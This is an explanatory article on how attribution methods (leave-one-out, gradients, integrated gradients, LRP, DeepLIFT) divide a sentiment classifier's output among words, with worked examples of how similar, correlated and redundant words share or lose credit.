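# Word relevance in sentiment classifiers when similar or correlated words share credit

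## How a sentiment classifier's output is divided among words

A sentiment classifier is a program that takes a text, such as a film review, and scores how positive or negative it is. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and their output doesn't show which words produced it. After the network has produced its output, attribution methods divide it among the words of the text, giving each word a number for its part in the prediction. Developers use these numbers to find mistakes in what a network has learned. For example, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan found in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) that a network for sorting questions by type of answer treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

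Dividing the output is easy when each word adds a fixed amount to it. It is much harder when words overlap, as when a reviewer calls a film both "superb" and "excellent" and either word alone would have led to the same prediction. Different methods then divide the same output differently, and a word the classifier relies on can receive little or no credit.

### From text to score

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words in older systems and words or fragments of words in most current ones. The classifier then replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers learned from text, in which words with similar uses tend to have similar lists. A text of L tokens thus becomes a grid of L × D numbers, where D is the length of one embedding. The layers of the network turn this grid into one raw score per class, the logit. A final step, the softmax function, converts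 the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

With only two classes, positive and negative, a single logit z is enough, and the probability of "positive" is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

An attribution method can divide either the logit or the probability among the words. The choice matters because the same change in the logit can change the probability by different amounts. Raising the logit from 0 to 2 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, while raising it from 4 to 6 raises the probability only from 0.982 to 0.998. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) take the logit as the quantity to explain. F(x) denotes the logit for an input x.

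Research in this area often uses two collections of film reviews. *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) introduced the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). It contains 11,855 sentences, each with a parse tree that breaks it into nested phrases, and 215,154 of those phrases have sentiment labels. The labels run from "very negative" to "very positive" in five steps, though researchers often drop the neutral sentences and merge the rest into two classes. The IMDB set, which Maas and colleagues published in 2011, consists of whole reviews. A reviewer can state the same judgement several times in a whole review, so overlap between words is more likely there than in a single sentence. In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020), "IMDB" refers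 to a different and much smaller set, with 1,399 training reviews.

### Relevance scores and baselines

A relevance score is the number an attribution method assigns to one word for its part in one prediction. Its sign depends on the target class. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) computes scores for the class "very negative" on the SST sentence "it's neither as romantic nor as thrilling as it should be". "Romantic" and "thrilling" get negative scores because they count against that class. If the target were "very positive", their signs would probably flip.

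A word's relevance score can change from one prediction to another, unlike its place in a ranking over a whole corpus. The same study found that "n't" and "not" had negative scores for the class "very negative" when followed by a word like "waste" or "horrible", and positive scores when followed by favourable words such as "funny" or "good", so no single corpus-wide score for "not" could represent both cases. When the researchers ranked all words in the test sentences by their scores for "very positive", the top ten included "funnier", "charm" and "gorgeous", but also "screen" and "wall". Such a ranking is useful for spotting oddities in what a classifier has learned, but it does not explain any particular prediction.

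To measure what a word's presence does, one also has to decide what its absence means. The baseline is the input that stands for "no information": usually a mask token in place of each word, or an embedding of zeros. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend zeros for text, on the grounds that training tends to leave unimportant words with short embedding vectors, even though an all-zero input corresponds to no actual sentence. (What to put in place of a removed word is a problem of its own.) Given a baseline x′, the value function v(S) is the classifier's output when only the words in the set S count as present, minus its output when none do. For the full set of words N this gives

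v(N) = F(x) − F(x′),

and most attribution methods aim to divide exactly this difference. "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", as Sarpong and Commey put it, and the baseline is the first of the assumptions.

### Removing words and following gradients

The most direct method removes one word and measures the change. The leave-one-out score of word i is

F(x) − F(x without word i) = v(N) − v(N without i).

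One way to score a word is to remove it, leave all the others in place, and measure how the classifier's output changes. For a text of n words, this takes n + 1 runs of the classifier. The score is easy to interpret because it is the result of an actual experiment.

Gradient methods avoid the repeated runs that removal requires. The gradient ∂F/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes when the input number xᵢ changes slightly, and one backward pass through the network computes it for all inputs. *Interpreto* (2025), the paper for the attribution software library of the same name, relates gradients to removal by describing them as the limit of ever smaller perturbations of the input.

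A gradient on its own measures sensitivity, which is not the same as contribution. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with two investments whose value after ten years is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 to the final capital and the second only $10,000. Multiplying the gradient by the input recovers these contributions, and the resulting method is known as gradient times input:

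xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ

Both versions can miss a variable's contribution where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2, the gradient and gradient times input are both zero, although x is responsible for the whole rise from 0 to 1.

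Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over the straight line from the baseline to the input instead of taking it at the input alone:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the input). In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half, so its average is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in output. In general, the scores of all inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′). This property, called completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice, a sum over points on the line approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and they advise checking the total each time. The method remains in common use, and *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*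 (2026) treats it as the main gradient-based technique for scoring sentiment-bearing words.

Completeness restricts the total but not the division. Two methods can both satisfy it and disagree about every individual word.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, works backwards through the network. It starts by assigning the output neuron a relevance equal to the class score. Each neuron then passes its relevance down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed to its value. If neuron j has the value zⱼ = Σ zᵢwᵢⱼ, where the wᵢⱼ are the connection weights, neuron i receives from it the share

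(zᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ,

apart from a small term that keeps the denominator away from zero. A neuron's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives. The total stays the same from layer to layer, except for whatever the network's constant terms (biases) absorb, until it reaches the input. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, were the first to apply the procedure to text, with a network that sorted newsgroup posts by topic.

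The 2017 sentiment study by Arras and colleagues, done before transformers took over text classification, used a bi-directional LSTM. This network processes a sentence word by word, once forwards and once backwards, and has gates that control how much information each step retains. A gate multiplies another neuron's value by a number between 0 and 1, and the LRP rules of the time did not cover such multiplication. Arras and colleagues gave all the relevance to the other neuron and none to the gate, reasoning that the gate's effect is already reflected in the size of the value it lets through. They then deleted up to five words from each of 1,849 SST sentences, in order of their scores. In correctly classified sentences, deleting the words with the highest LRP scores lowered accuracy faster than deleting those with the highest squared gradients. In misclassified sentences, deleting the words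 with the lowest LRP scores corrected the most predictions.

This is decent evidence that LRP found words the network used, but squared gradients were a weak baseline. They are never negative, so they cannot identify words that count against a class, and in the misclassified sentences they did worse than random deletion. The network's accuracy was also modest, at 46.3% on five classes and 82.9% on two.

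Researchers have since extended LRP to transformers. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) describes a 2021 method that propagates relevance through all of a transformer's layers and combines it with the gradients of the attention weights. Sundararajan and colleagues raised a more basic objection to LRP. They constructed two networks with identical outputs for every input and showed that LRP scores them differently. LRP's results therefore depend partly on how a network carries out a computation, while gradients and integrated gradients depend only on the function it computes. However, Ancona and colleagues proved that the common form of LRP is identical to gradient times input when all of a network's nonlinearities are ReLUs, so the two families are more similar than this difference suggests.

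### From embedding dimensions to words

Gradient methods and LRP produce a score for each number in the input grid, and a word has D of those. The usual way to reach one score per word is to add them up. If R(t, d) is the score of dimension d in the embedding of word t, then

R(t) = R(t, 1) + R(t, 2) + … + R(t, D).

Summing the scores of a word's embedding dimensions preserves completeness, because regrouping the terms doesn't change the total. Some researchers take the mean instead, which divides every word's score by the number of dimensions, D, and so doesn't change how the words rank. Others take the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares.

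The way a word's many values are combined into one score can matter as much as the choice of method. Atanasova and colleagues compared the mean and the norm on five measures of quality, including agreement with words that people had marked as important. For a transformer on tweet sentiment, gradient times input averaged 0.754 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with the norm and 0.307 with the mean, while random scores averaged 0.185. They suspect that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between words. The sum ranks words in the same order as the mean, so it has the same weakness on any measure that depends only on that order. But the norm discards the sign, and its values no longer add up to the output, so the sum is better for dividing the output among words, even if it is worse for highlighting important ones.

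If a tokeniser splits "unwatchable" into "un", "watch" and "able", adding the three fragments' scores from integrated gradients or LRP gives a score for the whole word. Adding leave-one-out scores may not, because removing all three fragments at once can change the classifier's output by a different amount from the sum of the changes when each is removed separately.

### A classifier in which everything adds up

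One type of classifier makes all these differences disappear. A linear bag-of-words classifier ignores word order, counts how often each vocabulary word occurs, multiplies each count by a fixed weight and adds the results to a constant b:

F(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

Suppose the vocabulary has three words, "good" (weight 1.5), "moving" (2.0) and "slow" (−1.0), and b = 0.3. The review "good cast, good music, moving but slow" has the counts 2, 1 and 1, so its logit is 0.3 + 3.0 + 2.0 − 1.0 = 4.3. The baseline, with all counts at zero, has a logit of 0.3, which leaves a difference of 4.0 to divide among the three words.

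| Word | Weight | Count | Leave-one-out | Gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1.5 | 2 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| moving | 2.0 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| slow | −1.0 | 1 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Leave-one-out here sets a word's count to zero and measures the change in the logit, which falls from 4.3 to 1.3 without "good". Because a linear function has the same gradient everywhere, averaging the gradient along a line doesn't change it, so integrated gradients equal gradient times input. LRP assigns each word its own term in the sum. Every method except the plain gradient gives weight times count. The plain gradient leaves out the count, so it ranks "moving" above "good".

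Conventions differ slightly. For a linear classifier, *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) also divides the constant equally among the words present, which here would give 3.1, 2.1 and −0.9, a total of 4.3. Shapley values, which average a word's effect over all orders of adding the words, give the same product of weight and input when the baseline is zero. *From TF-IDF to Transformers* (2026) reports this product for a linear sentiment classifier whose inputs are TF-IDF values, word counts scaled down for words that occur in many documents.

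The scores in the table also predict the effect of removing several words together. Removing "good" and "moving" lowers the logit by 5.0, exactly the sum of their scores. Ancona and colleagues proved that leave-one-out, gradient times input, integrated gradients and the common form of LRP all have this property for groups of every size only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. They also proved that the methods then give the same scores. They found that a very shallow network on IMDB reviews behaved almost linearly, with each word contributing independently of its context, and all the methods agreed. With an LSTM on the same reviews, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a close relative of LRP, no longer agreed.

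### When effects do not add

The methods no longer agree when the three-word classifier's probability is divided among the words instead of its logit. The classifier gives the review a 0.987 probability of being positive. Removing "good" lowers this by 0.201 and removing "moving" lowers it by 0.078, for a sum of 0.279, yet removing both lowers it by 0.655. The score of "good" alone is 0.201 by leave-one-out, 0.040 by gradient times input and 0.309 by integrated gradients. All three scores are calculated correctly. They differ because the probability curve is almost flat near 1, a condition known as saturation, and each method takes a different amount of the curve into account.

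Using the logit removes this source of disagreement, but a neural network's inner layers also apply nonlinear functions and multiply values together. Sarpong and Commey give the simplest case, F = x₁x₂ with both inputs at 1. Neither input has any effect when the other is 0. Integrated gradients gives each input ½ from the baseline (0, 0), but gives the second input the full 1 from the baseline (1, 0). Leave-one-out, which here sets one input at a time to 0, gives each input a score of 1, so the scores add up to 2 although the output is only 1.

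In each of these cases, two inputs jointly produce an effect, but the method gives each input only one number. Sundararajan and colleagues note that their own method does not address interactions between inputs. In sentiment classification, the joint effect is often that two words support the same judgement and either adds little once the other is present. Every attribution method contains a rule, which its users may not know, that determines whether the credit for this shared evidence goes to one word, to both or to neither.

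## Words that are similar, correlated or redundant

Two words can be similar in meaning, correlated in which texts they appear in, or redundant in their effect on a classifier's output. Work on attribution often treats these as one problem. For example, *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists both synonyms and duplicated sensors as correlated inputs. Readings from two sensors on the same machine rise and fall together, but synonyms may rarely share a text, because a reviewer who has called a film "superb" has less reason to call it "excellent" as well. The difference matters for relevance scores because correlation affects which words a classifier learns to rely on, while redundancy affects how an attribution method divides a single prediction among the words.

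### Three relations between words

Similar words are close in meaning, and a classifier tends to treat them alike. The usual measure of similarity is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two words' embedding vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Two words are correlated when the presence of one in a text predicts the presence of the other. One can check this by comparing how many texts in a corpus contain both words with how many would by chance. If "superb" occurs in 50 of 1,000 reviews and "excellent" in 100, about 5 reviews would contain both by chance. If 30 did, the words would be strongly correlated, whereas if only 1 did, the presence of either word would make the other less likely.

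Redundant words are words in one text whose joint effect on the classifier's output is smaller than the sum of their separate effects. For two words i and j that favour the target class, this means

v({i, j}) < v({i}) + v({j}).

Redundancy therefore depends on a particular classifier and a particular text, as well as on the words.

Similarity, correlation and redundancy don't imply one another. "Superb" and "excellent" are similar, but they are uncorrelated if writers who use one are neither more nor less likely to use the other. They are also not redundant in a linear bag-of-words classifier, because each word adds its full weight to the logit whether or not the other is present.

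*Tackling the Poor Assumptions of Naive Bayes Text Classifiers* (Rennie, Shih and colleagues, 2003) gives the example of "San" and "Francisco", which are about as correlated as two words can be but have unrelated meanings. Their effects add exactly in the logit of a linear classifier, so even a near-perfect correlation does not make words redundant.

"Fun" and "heartbreaking" differ in meaning, and few films are both. Suppose each word adds 3 to a logit that starts at 0. Either word alone raises the probability of "positive" from 0.50 to 0.95, and both together raise it to 0.998. The separate effects on the probability add up to 0.91, but the joint effect is only 0.50. The two words are therefore redundant when explaining the probability, but not when explaining the logit.

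Whether two words are redundant also depends on the rest of the text. If other words in the review have already lowered the logit to −4, either word alone raises the probability only from 0.02 to 0.27, while both raise it to 0.88. The joint effect, 0.86, is now larger than the sum of the separate effects, 0.50. A dictionary or a corpus is therefore enough to compile a list of similar or correlated words, but not a list of redundant ones.

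### The two-word example

The simplest case of complete redundancy is a text such as "great film, wonderful cast", for a classifier whose output depends only on "great" and "wonderful". The value function has four entries:

| Words present | v |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| "great" only | 1 |
| "wonderful" only | 1 |
| both | 1 |

The separate effects add up to 2 and the joint effect is 1, so whichever word comes second adds nothing. Swapping the two words also leaves the table unchanged, so if a method gives them different scores, the difference must come from the method or from the inner workings of the network.

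More than one function produces the values in the table. Let x₁ and x₂ each equal 1 when the corresponding word is present and 0 when it is absent. Then both 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), which is a two-word version of the earlier saturation example, and max(x₁, x₂) give these values.

Convolutional networks often use maxima. A detector scans the text for a pattern, and a pooling layer keeps only its strongest response. Arras and colleagues used such a network in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*. Their version of layer-wise relevance propagation passes all of a detector's relevance to the position with the strongest response, a rule they call "winner-take-all". If "great" produced even a slightly stronger response than "wonderful", "wonderful" would receive no relevance from that detector.

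Training favors such a function when the data contain reviews with either word alone and reviews with both, and the second word doesn't make a positive label more likely. A linear classifier cannot represent this pattern in its logit, because it always adds the two weights. In real networks, a second word of praise usually adds something, but less than it would alone.

### Words that accompany praise without expressing it

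A word can also correlate with the label, the class that the training data give for a text. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) uses the example of "Spielberg", which is frequent in positive reviews because reviewers liked many of Steven Spielberg's films. The name doesn't express praise, but it tends to correlate with words that do, because they share its correlation with the label. If "Spielberg" and "wonderful" are both more common in positive reviews, a review that contains one is, other things being equal, more likely than average to contain the other.

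Wang and Culotta call the relationship between a word and a label genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to be a determining factor in choosing the label. Otherwise they call it spurious. Two annotators who applied this definition agreed on 96% of the words.

The candidates for annotation were the words with the largest weights in a logistic regression, a linear classifier. The annotated set contained 90 spurious and 174 genuine words for single sentences from film reviews, and 119 spurious and 100 genuine words for Amazon Kindle reviews. "Seagal", the surname of an actor in martial-arts films, had a larger negative weight than "failure". A sentiment classifier can therefore rely heavily on words that express no sentiment.

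To tell the two kinds apart automatically, Wang and Culotta looked for pairs of sentences that differ mainly in one word. For each sentence containing a given word, they took up to five words on either side and used embeddings from BERT, a pretrained transformer, to find the most similar context in a sentence without that word. The positive fragment "it's refreshing to see a movie that" matched the negative fragment "it's rare to see a movie that", which suggests that "refreshing" affects the label. A fragment about the direction of "spielberg" matched one about the direction of "kevin", and both were positive, which suggests that the name makes no difference.

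A second classifier, trained on summaries of these matches, then predicted which words were spurious. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random spurious word as more suspect than a random genuine one, was 0.78 for the film reviews and 0.66 for the Kindle reviews. Guessing would give 0.5, so the classifier is useful but far from reliable. Many of its errors were on words too rare to have good matches.

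Removing the suspect words raised the sentiment classifier's AUC by up to 20% on film-review sentences where a spurious word suggests the wrong sentiment, such as a negative sentence about a Spielberg film, and by up to 30% on the Kindle reviews. But performance fell by about 20% on sentences where the spurious word suggests the right sentiment, and because these were more numerous, overall performance declined. A classifier that uses "Spielberg" is more accurate on data like its training data. A high relevance score for the name can therefore be faithful, even though it looks like an error to anyone who expects high scores to go to words of praise.

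### How training divides weight between words that occur together

When two words always occur together, the training data cannot show which of them matters. Their weights then depend on the type of classifier and the training method.

Naive Bayes estimates how frequent each word is in each class and multiplies these frequencies as if words occurred independently within a class. Suppose a corpus has equally many positive and negative reviews, "hidden" and "gem" occur only in the phrase "hidden gem", and the phrase is four times as frequent in positive reviews. Going by the phrase alone, the correct odds that a review containing it is positive are 4:1, a probability of 0.80. Naive Bayes multiplies the odds by 4 for "hidden" and by 4 again for "gem", giving 16:1, or 0.94. In the logit, each word has a weight of ln 4 ≈ 1.39, so the phrase contributes 2.77, twice the correct amount.

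This double counting can change the predicted class. Rennie and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates documents about Boston from documents about San Francisco, where each city's name is equally common in its own class. A document that mentions Boston five times and San Francisco three times is wrongly classified as being about San Francisco, because "San" and "Francisco" are counted as six pieces of evidence and "Boston" as only five.

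One remedy is to divide all the weights of a class by their total size. Together with a correction for classes of unequal size, this raised accuracy from 0.582 to 0.889 on the Industry Sector collection, but only from 0.848 to 0.857 on newsgroup posts, where the classes were about equal in size. Much of the gain may therefore come from the correction for class size. Dividing by the total doesn't change the weights of "San" and "Francisco" relative to the other words of their class, so it improves the prediction without changing how the two words share the credit.

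Correlation leads to double counting only if it also holds within each class. Suppose that "superb" and "gripping" each occur in 40% of positive and 10% of negative reviews, independently within each class. They then occur together in 8.5% of all reviews, more than the 6.25% expected by chance. They are correlated only because both depend on the label, so odds of 16:1 that a review containing both is positive are correct.

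Logistic regression has the same linear form as naive Bayes, but it fits all the weights jointly to the labels. For this reason, as O'Connor (2020) notes in the lecture slides *Logistic Regression Classifiers*, correlated features don't double count. If "hidden" and "gem" both occur x times in every review, their joint contribution to the logit is

w₁x + w₂x = (w₁ + w₂)x.

The data determine only the sum of the two weights, which is about 1.4 if the phrase is rare. The pairs 0.7 and 0.7, 1.4 and 0, and 3.4 and −2.0 fit equally well. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) write in the textbook chapter *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* that a weight represents how important a feature is to the decision. Here, that interpretation is reliable for the sum but not for either weight alone.

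Something other than the data, such as chance, then determines how the two words divide the weight. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that improves the fit. Because "hidden" and "gem" always have the same count, each step changes both weights by the same amount, and any difference between their starting values persists. For example, weights that start at 0.3 and −0.1 end at 0.9 and 0.5. A different random start divides the weight differently but gives the same predictions.

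Developers usually add a penalty on large weights, which can also settle the matter. Suppose the penalty lowers the sum from 1.4 to 1.2. The L2 penalty, used in ridge regression, is the sum of the squared weights, while the L1 penalty, used in the lasso, is the sum of their absolute values. They compare as follows:

| Weights of "hidden" and "gem" | L2 penalty | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.72 | 1.2 |
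| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.90 | 1.2 |
| 1.2 and 0 | 1.44 | 1.2 |
| 2.2 and −1.0 | 5.84 | 3.2 |

The L2 penalty is lowest for the equal split, so the classifier learns 0.6 and 0.6. The L1 penalty rules out weights of opposite sign but is the same for every other split, so the result depends on the optimisation algorithm. An algorithm that starts both weights at zero and fully optimises one at a time gives the whole 1.2 to the word it reaches first. If it goes through the vocabulary in alphabetical order, "gem" gets 1.2 and "hidden" gets 0.

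Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, proved that in linear regression with squared error, two identical predictors always get equal weights under a strictly convex penalty such as L2. They also proved that under L1, a solution remains a solution if the sum of the two weights is divided differently between them, as long as the weights don't have opposite signs. The L2 argument also works for logistic regression. Swapping the two weights changes neither the predictions nor the penalty, and averaging the original weights with the swapped ones keeps the predictions the same but lowers the penalty, unless the weights were already equal.

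Words rarely coincide perfectly, so the more useful question is what happens when they nearly do. Zou and Hastie say that a method has the grouping effect if it tends to give highly correlated predictors equal weights. Their elastic net combines both penalties, with strengths λ₁ for L1 and λ₂ for L2. For standardised predictors and two weights βᵢ and βⱼ of the same sign, they showed that, before a final rescaling of all weights,

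|βᵢ − βⱼ| / ‖y‖₁ ≤ (1/λ₂) · √(2(1 − ρ)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two predictors and ‖y‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the outcomes. With λ₂ = 1, the right-hand side is 0.2 for a correlation of 0.98 and 1.0 for a correlation of 0.5, so the guarantee weakens quickly. The lasso has no such guarantee. From a group of highly correlated predictors it tends to select just one, and which one it selects is more or less arbitrary. Zou and Hastie regarded this as a defect for their own main application, finding groups of genes that act together, and it is equally awkward for anyone who reads a classifier's weights as a list of the words that matter.

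### Why synonyms get similar weights

The grouping effect requires words to occur in the same texts, so it cannot explain why a classifier would treat "superb" and "excellent" alike if they seldom appear together. A bag-of-words classifier has to learn each word's weight from that word's own occurrences. A neural network can treat the two words alike if their embeddings are similar.

Take a classifier that scores a word by multiplying its embedding a with a vector of weights w, giving w·a. For a second word with the embedding b, the two scores differ by

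|w·a − w·b| = |w·(a − b)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖a − b‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If w has length 2 and the embeddings are 0.3 apart, the scores differ by at most 0.6. Even a word that never occurs in the labelled reviews thus gets a score close to those of its neighbours.

This bound is closely related to the one for the elastic net. Two embeddings of length 1 with cosine similarity c are √(2(1 − c)) apart, and the same expression appears in Zou and Hastie's result. In both cases, words with nearby vectors get similar weights. Zou and Hastie's vectors record which texts a word occurs in, whereas an embedding is meant to record how writers use the word.

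The bound is only an upper limit, so two words with nearby embeddings can still have quite different effects if w is long or if a network applies many further layers. Words with nearby embeddings may also differ in meaning. The word2vec embeddings that Arras and colleagues used come from a network trained to predict a word from the average embedding of the words around it, so words that fit the same contexts tend to be close together. Words of opposite sentiment often fit the same contexts. For example, Wang and Culotta's procedure matched a cast having "a lot of fun" with a comedy that has "a lot of unfunny".

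Training on labelled reviews can change the embeddings further, because a correlation in the training data can make words similar within the model even when no reader would call them similar. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) shows that spurious correlations cause unrelated words to cluster in the embedding space, and introduces a metric that uses this clustering to detect such words. A classifier trained on film reviews might move "Spielberg" towards "wonderful" in this way, and then treat the two alike.

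### Equally accurate classifiers that credit different words

The weights for "hidden" and "gem" lead to different scores for the same review. In the table below, the constant and the weights of all other words are zero.

| Classifier | Score of "hidden" | Score of "gem" | Logit for "a hidden gem" | Logit for "a gem of a film" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 1.39 | 1.39 | 2.77 | 1.39 |
| Logistic regression, L2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
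| Logistic regression, L1, all weight on "hidden" | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, L1, all weight on "gem" | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The predictions of the three logistic regressions can differ only when a review uses one of the two words without the other, so accuracy on a corpus where the words always occur together cannot distinguish them. Because the classifiers are linear, the attribution methods agree on the scores in the table. Each set of scores correctly describes its own classifier, so a better attribution method would not remove the differences between the classifiers' scores.

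Arras and colleagues found something similar with two real classifiers, a linear bag-of-words model and a convolutional network, trained on the same newsgroup posts. The two were about equally accurate, but when the researchers used the relevance scores to build a summary vector of each document, the network scored clearly higher on their measure of explanatory power. This is only indirect evidence, because the classifiers differ in more than how they share weight among overlapping words, but it does show that classifiers with similar accuracy can produce different explanations.

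One response is to define importance so that arbitrary differences between classifiers don't affect it. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026) argue in *Disentangled Feature Importance* that the right treatment of shared information depends on the purpose. Someone who wants the smallest sufficient set of inputs should treat it as redundant, so "gem" gets no credit once "hidden" is available. Someone who wants to know which inputs carry the signal should credit both words.

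Du and colleagues transform the inputs into independent components, measure the importance of each component, and divide it among the original inputs. For linear regression with normally distributed inputs, this reproduces a 1993 formula by Genizi for dividing the explained variance. As the correlation between two inputs approaches 1, the formula gives each half of their joint share, regardless of how the regression splits the weight between them.

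That stability has a drawback, because Du and colleagues aim to describe how inputs relate to outcomes in the population and use a fitted model only to estimate this. Their method would give "hidden" half the credit even if the classifier in use had a weight of zero for it. This is reasonable for a study of how reviewers write, but it would mislead a developer who wants to know what that classifier will do with the next review.

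For such a developer, a score of zero for "gem" in "a hidden gem" can have two causes. If training put all the weight on "hidden", the zero is correct. If the classifier responds fully to either word alone, as in the two-word example, it does use "gem" and the zero is misleading. To find out which is true, the developer can delete "hidden" and run the classifier again. The output will fall in the first case and stay the same in the second.

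## Removing one word when another says the same

In the two-word example, where either "great" or "wonderful" is enough, the leave-one-out score of "great" is

v({great, wonderful}) − v({wonderful}) = 1 − 1 = 0,

and "wonderful" also scores 0. Yet deleting both words lowers the output from 1 to 0, so together they account for the whole prediction. Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, describe the same problem for any set of equivalent features, each of which is enough alone. Removal gives every one of them zero importance, and they suggest that equal importance for each could be preferable.

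### Why the gradient is also zero

Gradients fail here for the same reason. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) from the two-word example can also be written as

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂),

which is flat around (1, 1), so the gradient and gradient times input are both 0 for each word, as in the earlier one-variable example. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a small network that computes this function to show that removal and gradient methods both break down under saturation.

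DeepLIFT replaces the slope at the input with the average slope between the baseline and the input. From (0, 0) to (1, 1), the value entering the ReLU falls by 2 and the value leaving it falls by 1. DeepLIFT therefore uses a slope of ½ instead of 0, and each word scores ½. One can also reverse leave-one-out by keeping one word and removing all the others.

| Method | "great" | "wonderful" | Sum |
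|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT, integrated gradients | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Keeping the word alone | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Most redundancy is only partial. In the earlier example, where "fun" and "heartbreaking" each add 3 to the logit, deleting either word lowers the probability of "positive" by about 0.045, while deleting both lowers it by 0.50. The two leave-one-out scores add up to less than a fifth of the joint effect. Deleting words in pairs helps only if no more than two words are redundant with each other. If the review also contains "superb", and any one of the three words is enough to produce the same output, deleting any two changes nothing.

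*UNMASK* (2026) gives evidence that trained classifiers contain rules that any one of several words can satisfy. It describes ten leading features of a classifier trained on SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, as logical expressions of this kind. One is true if a text contains "great", "excellent", "fine", "admirable" or "promisingly". But "great" appears in three of the ten expressions, with different words each time. Deleting it from a sentence that also contains "excellent" would leave one expression true and could make the other two false, so the two words are probably only partly redundant.

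### Necessity and sufficiency

A word is necessary for a prediction if removing it changes the prediction, and sufficient if the prediction stays the same when only that word remains. In the two-word example, each word is sufficient and neither is necessary. If a classifier needs both words of "not bad" to predict "positive", each is necessary but neither is sufficient, so leave-one-out gives each word a score of 1, while testing each word alone gives 0. Testing each word alone is therefore no more reliable than removing it, because it misses words that work only in combination.

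Whether a word is necessary or sufficient also depends on what counts as the same prediction. "Fun" and "heartbreaking" each give a probability of 0.95 alone and 0.998 together. If the same prediction means a probability of at least 0.90, each word is sufficient and neither is necessary. If it means at least 0.99, each is necessary and neither is sufficient.

*Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) measures necessity and sufficiency separately for hate speech classifiers. To remove a word, the method samples replacements that fit the context, using texts labelled as neutral. It explains only predictions of hate speech, because it is hard to say why "I would like some coffee" is *not* hateful. A two-class sentiment classifier has no neutral class. If it rates an empty text as positive, even "film" is sufficient for a positive prediction.

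### What a score of zero implies

The inference from a zero score to an unimportant word has three premises:

1. Deleting "great", with every other word in place, leaves the output unchanged.
2. If deleting a word leaves the output unchanged in one context, the output doesn't depend on that word.
3. A word on which the output doesn't depend is unimportant to the prediction.

Deleting either "great" or "wonderful" alone leaves the output at 1, but deleting both lowers it to 0, so a word can matter even when removing it alone has no effect. According to Khakzar and colleagues, a feature contributes nothing if removing it has no effect whichever other features are present. In a text of n words, each word has 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations of other words to check, and leave-one-out tests only the one where all of them are present. That one test is enough for the logit of a linear classifier, because the words'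 effects add.

The best defence of leave-one-out is that it correctly measures a narrower quantity, the change in the prediction when only that word is deleted. A developer who wants to know whether one missing word could change a prediction should get 0 for "great", and a score of ½ would be misleading.

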